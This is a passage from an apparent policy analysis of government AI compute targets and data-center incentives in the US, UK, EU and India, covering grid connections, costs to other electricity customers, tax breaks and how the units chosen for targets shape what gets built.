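A government can tax and inspect data centers on its territory, and it has more bargaining power over a company that has sunk money there than over one serving the country from abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that nobody can stockpile AI services, so a country that relies on foreign providers could lose access in a crisis. The UK government's November 2025 policy paper *Delivering AI Growth Zones* likewise calls domestic data centers "essential for protecting sensitive data" and for resilience against global shocks.

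But a data center run by a foreign company brings only part of this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that the host country doesn't automatically control the models there, and that a locally installed model falls behind without its maker's updates. They add that the delay in sending data to a distant data center doesn't matter for most current uses of AI. A company can therefore rent chips in an allied country with little loss of quality, and start immediately instead of waiting years for a power connection.

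The local economic benefits of data centers are small for the money invested. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, a proposed £10 billion campus in Northumberland would create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. Tax revenue could be worth more, unless the government gives it up to attract the project.

The security benefit is more convincing, but it requires a fixed amount of compute rather than a share of the world's. If a defense ministry needs 10,000 H100e at home for secret work, it still needs 10,000 when the world's stock triples, unless its own work has grown. The only benefit that depends on the share is influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could gain influence like an oil exporter's by threatening to take it offline. That seems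 doubtful for most hosts, because the US government would be unlikely to approve more chips for a country that had shut down an American company's data center.

### Will the market supply too little?

Companies are investing heavily in AI data centers, so any shortage of compute is in particular countries rather than global. Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute but about 25 percent of the world's economic output, according to Europe 2031. European firms may be renting compute elsewhere because it is cheaper or available sooner, so this gap doesn't prove that the market has failed.

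IFP identifies a clearer market failure in security. A developer that pays for protection against the best state hackers may fall behind its competitors, while the public bears much of the damage if someone steals a model. IFP therefore proposed that the US government help developers with power and permits in return for security commitments. This is a good argument for protecting compute better, but it doesn't support building more compute.

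In Britain the problem may be too few customers. Developers have announced no tenants for more than two-fifths of the country's proposed data center capacity, and only 13 percent is under construction, according to a Science Works analysis that Koopman (2026) reported in October in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*. Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, concluded that "demand for UK compute might be low too". Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, found that much of the existing capacity is unused. Neither finding proves that demand is low, because developers often keep tenants' names secret, and empty space built for ordinary servers may lack the power and cooling for AI chips.

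Demand matters a great deal to investors. In the Carnegie model, a 5 percent rise in revenue increases the value of a 100 MW American data center by about 8.5 percent, or roughly $850 million. Opening a year earlier would add less, $550 million.

Even where a market supplies too little, public support can go to projects that would have happened anyway. American Opportunity Zones, for example, give tax breaks to investors in poorer areas. In *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones*, Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2026) found that, when choosing the zones, state governors had favored places where developers were already planning construction. The study isn't about AI, but politicians choosing sites for data centers have the same incentive to pick places where construction will soon be visible.

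### Is power the limit?

Most of the data center requests in Britain's queue for grid connections can't be real. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the energy regulator Ofgem counted about 315 data center projects asking for a total of 73 GW. Only about 2 GW was connected. The 73 GW is more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the start of the year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of requests vanish when developers have to pay. If that happened in Britain, about 24 GW would remain, still 12 times what is connected.

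One project gives more direct evidence that a late grid connection can make demand look weaker than it was. The British company Nscale planned an AI data center in Loughton, Essex, with Microsoft as its main tenant. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, reported that the grid couldn't supply enough power. Microsoft then withdrew from the delayed project, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*.

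The price of electricity is a much smaller obstacle than its availability. In early 2025 IFP put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity added only about 5 percent to that annual cost, roughly $560, so companies will pay much more for power they can get now.

A faster grid connection also helps only if there is enough electricity to send through it. IFP regarded new power plants that can run around the clock as the main bottleneck for the largest American sites. If a government shortens its connection studies without adding generation, data centers may just end up waiting for new power plants instead.

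Chip supply may limit the world's total AI compute more than power connections do. Europe 2031 assumes that factories already produce AI chips at close to their maximum rate. If so, a country that connects data centers faster attracts chips that would have gone elsewhere, and the world's total compute barely changes. That country still benefits, but if every government speeds up connections, they can't all gain share.

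### Can governments help at an acceptable cost?

Faster approvals are probably the cheapest help a government can give. In the Carnegie model, a 50 percent rise in electricity prices costs a 100 MW data center $221 million. If a 50 percent discount saves the owner the same amount, it is worth about as much as opening four months sooner. The discount costs the public money every year, while a faster decision costs some officials' salaries, though a shorter review may miss problems.

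The larger risk is to other electricity customers. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and a substation for a 500 MW data center and expects to recover the money through charges on the power the site draws. If the site draws only 43 percent of its request, as approved loads in Texas did in March 2026, other customers have to cover the remaining $285 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a 2024 EU study that found that overestimating peak demand had raised electricity prices for everyone. A contract that makes developers pay for the capacity they requested, even if they don't use it, removes much of this risk.

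Other customers still face some risk because the grid lasts longer than the chips. Operators replace AI chips every three to six years, while energy projects typically take longer to pay back their cost. If a data center closes after eight years, other customers may have to cover the remaining cost of a power line built to last forty. They might find a use for the line, but its location would have been chosen to suit the data center.

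Giving a data center priority access to the grid can delay other projects, even if the government spends no money. If an area has 300 MW to spare and the government gives all of it to a data center, a factory or housing development has to wait. That may be the right choice, but a ministry can judge this only if it knows what else is in the queue.

Tax breaks are the hardest to justify. India has offered foreign data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars. An American site would gain about as much by opening a year earlier. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that governments that use such incentives too freely take on much of the risk while companies keep much of the return. Countries may also undercut one another.

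### What four governments have aimed for

Governments have set their targets in different units, often without a measured stock behind them.

| Policy | What it counts | Where the figure came from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal land and permits | Projects above 100 MW or $500 million | Thresholds in an executive order | Largest working sites are not on federal land |
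| British compute roadmap | 6 GW of AI-capable data centers by 2030 | Government forecast of demand | About 1.8 GW of data centers of all kinds by mid-2026 |
| British AI Growth Zones | Investment and jobs | Mostly developers' estimates | Five zones, some financing and early works |
| EU gigafactories | 75,000 or 100,000 chips per site | A multiple of Europe's largest public AI machines | No contracts awarded |
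| Indian tax holiday | Foreign operators that serve customers worldwide | No compute target | About 5 GW of large projects announced, not necessarily because of the holiday |

In January 2025 the Biden administration opened federal land to AI data centers, on condition that they used clean energy and met security requirements. IFP objected that the order did too little to speed up permits or relieve the shortage of gas turbines, and that its security rules were too weak. President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which covers projects that add more than 100 MW of demand or cost at least $500 million. The Energy Department also chose four of its own sites for data centers.

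American compute has grown very quickly since then, but that is poor evidence that the federal measures worked. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene are not on federal land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the speed of such projects mainly to states that have cooperative utilities and issue permits quickly.

Britain set two targets in its *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025, the first of which was the 6 GW in the table. Developers completed a record 231 MW of data centers in 2025, according to figures from the property firm Savills in Specification Online's *UK data centre take-up continues to concentrate on London* (2026). They completed 48 MW in the first quarter of 2026, with about 66 MW more due by the end of the year. If they match the 2025 record every year from 2027, the country will have about 2.8 GW at the end of 2030. That is less than half the target, even if every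 ordinary data center is counted as AI-capable.

Even estimates of the UK capacity already under construction differ by a factor of 3.6. Savills counts 242 MW. *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, from the British trade research center CITP, gives 870 MW, plus almost 11 GW that developers have announced or have permission to build. Savills measures IT capacity and CITP measures electrical capacity, but cooling and other overheads can't account for so large a gap. The two probably disagree about which sites exist or when construction begins.

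The roadmap's second target is to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, to 420 exaFLOP/s. This equals twenty of the government's Isambard-AI supercomputers, or about 109,000 H100e, which is 7 percent of what Colossus 2 has today. The government rates Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips as fast as an H100, at 21 exaFLOP/s. That figure uses a higher rating that Nvidia quotes for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers. Dividing the target by the H100's lower 8-bit rating would therefore give 212,000 H100e, about twice too many.

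By January 2026 the government had named five AI Growth Zones and reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment and more than 15,000 expected jobs, but Dods Political Intelligence notes that these are mostly commitments and forecasts. A £300 million financing package is paying for an expansion and a second data center in Lanarkshire, and South Wales has its first announced customer. Dods found too little evidence to say how much of the activity would have happened without the zones.

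Some of the investment in the North East clearly would have happened without the zone. In *Zoned by the Applicants*, the blogger EuropeanPowell (2026) summarizes an investigation by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, after advising the group on it. Ten data centers there already had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone. Officials arrived at the promised £20 billion by estimating the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. The jobs figure came from the developer, and officials later scaled it down to get one for Lanarkshire.

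On October 28, 2026, the government added the Data Centre Covenant, which gives strategically important projects priority access to the grid in return for local benefits. It is too recent to have connected any projects. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) has five headings, covering bills, communities, the environment, jobs and security, and none is about an amount of compute.

The EU has chosen a more concrete target and made slower progress. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building AI "gigafactories" in June 2025 but did not open the bidding until July 30, 2026. Stargate Abilene received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by that December.

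Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to the Dutch industry group Holland High Tech. Each must be running within 18 months of the contract signing. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, Stan (2026) reports a budget of €10 billion in public money and €20 billion from private investors, of which only about €1 billion was committed. Most of the chips will be American.

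No bids for Europe's AI gigafactories had arrived by late October, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), and the organizers moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3. Two weeks later they postponed it again for one of the two lots, to February 4, 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the second delay to member states needing more time to approve their budgets. Bidders often wait until the last day, so the lack of early bids isn't alarming by itself. But a faster grid connection would not have prevented the second delay, since the stated reason was public funding.

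The seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips. If these were Nvidia's GB200s, they would equal about 1.5 million H100e, roughly what Colossus 2 has now. If the winners sign their contracts in the first half of 2027, the 18-month limit requires the sites to be running by the end of 2028. By then the world's stock may be several times larger. Newer chips would raise the sites' total, but the gigafactories are unlikely to increase Europe's share much.

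India's tax holiday doesn't address the country's main disadvantage, which is how long data centers take to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank India fifth of ten countries for data center returns, and estimate that building a year faster would move it to second. The holiday also applies to foreign operators that serve customers worldwide, so a data center could qualify even if Indians use little of its compute. It would count as Indian by location, but might not by ownership, operation or use.

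India has a second policy aimed at domestic users. Its government reported in 2025 that private providers had made about 38,000 AI chips available through the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidizes the rent for researchers and start-ups. The chips are of many types, so the total is a poor measure of computing power, but the program helps people who need compute now.

### How targets change what people build

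Officials and companies adapt to whatever a government counts. The table compares four imaginary projects. The two working campuses use GB200 chips, and the stored chips are H100s.

| Project | IT power announced | Chips bought | Working H100e | Used by domestic customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gigawatt campus that exists only as a plan | 1,000 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips in storage, waiting for a grid connection | 213 MW | 150,000 | 0 | 0 |
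| A foreign company's campus, 10 percent domestic use | 200 MW | 96,000 | 242,000 | 24,000 |
| A smaller campus, 80 percent domestic use | 100 MW | 48,000 | 121,000 | 97,000 |

A minister judged by announced gigawatts would favor the first project, and one judged by chips bought would favor the second. A minister with a target for the country's share of the world's working compute would favor the third, and only one judged by domestic use would favor the fourth.

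Targets set in gigawatts also reward inefficient chips. Europe 2031 estimates that China has 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute when measured in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100e. A country could reach a 1 GW target with Huawei chips that provide about 480,000 H100e or with Nvidia's latest chips, which would provide 1.2 million. Gigawatts are still the right unit for planning the grid, which has to supply the electricity however efficiently the chips use it.

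A target set in number of chips encourages developers to buy chips before they have the power to run them, and to buy cheap ones. A developer who needs 100,000 chips to qualify for support would be tempted by a discount on an older, slower model. The EU limits this somewhat by asking for advanced processors, but a minimum in H100e would be harder to game.

A region's share of world compute also depends on what everyone else builds. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will rise from 5 percent to 8 percent in 2028, then fall to just above 5 percent in 2031, even as its capacity grows to almost 21 GW. Europe would therefore miss an 8 percent target in 2031 despite having far more compute than when it met the target in 2028. Tripling the share to 15 percent, as in the scenario's more ambitious version, would take about 56 GW.

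A country's share of the world total also depends on which estimate is used. Published figures for the combined share of all countries other than the United States and China range from 10 to 18 percent. A ministry that switched from the lowest estimate to the highest could report that its country's share had nearly doubled, even if the country had installed no new chips.

Part of the EU's plan avoids several of these problems. The EU and participating states will buy computing time from the gigafactories, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). If they pay only for time they receive, owners will earn nothing from chips in storage. Public bodies could still book more hours than their researchers can use, so they should publish both the hours bought and the hours used.
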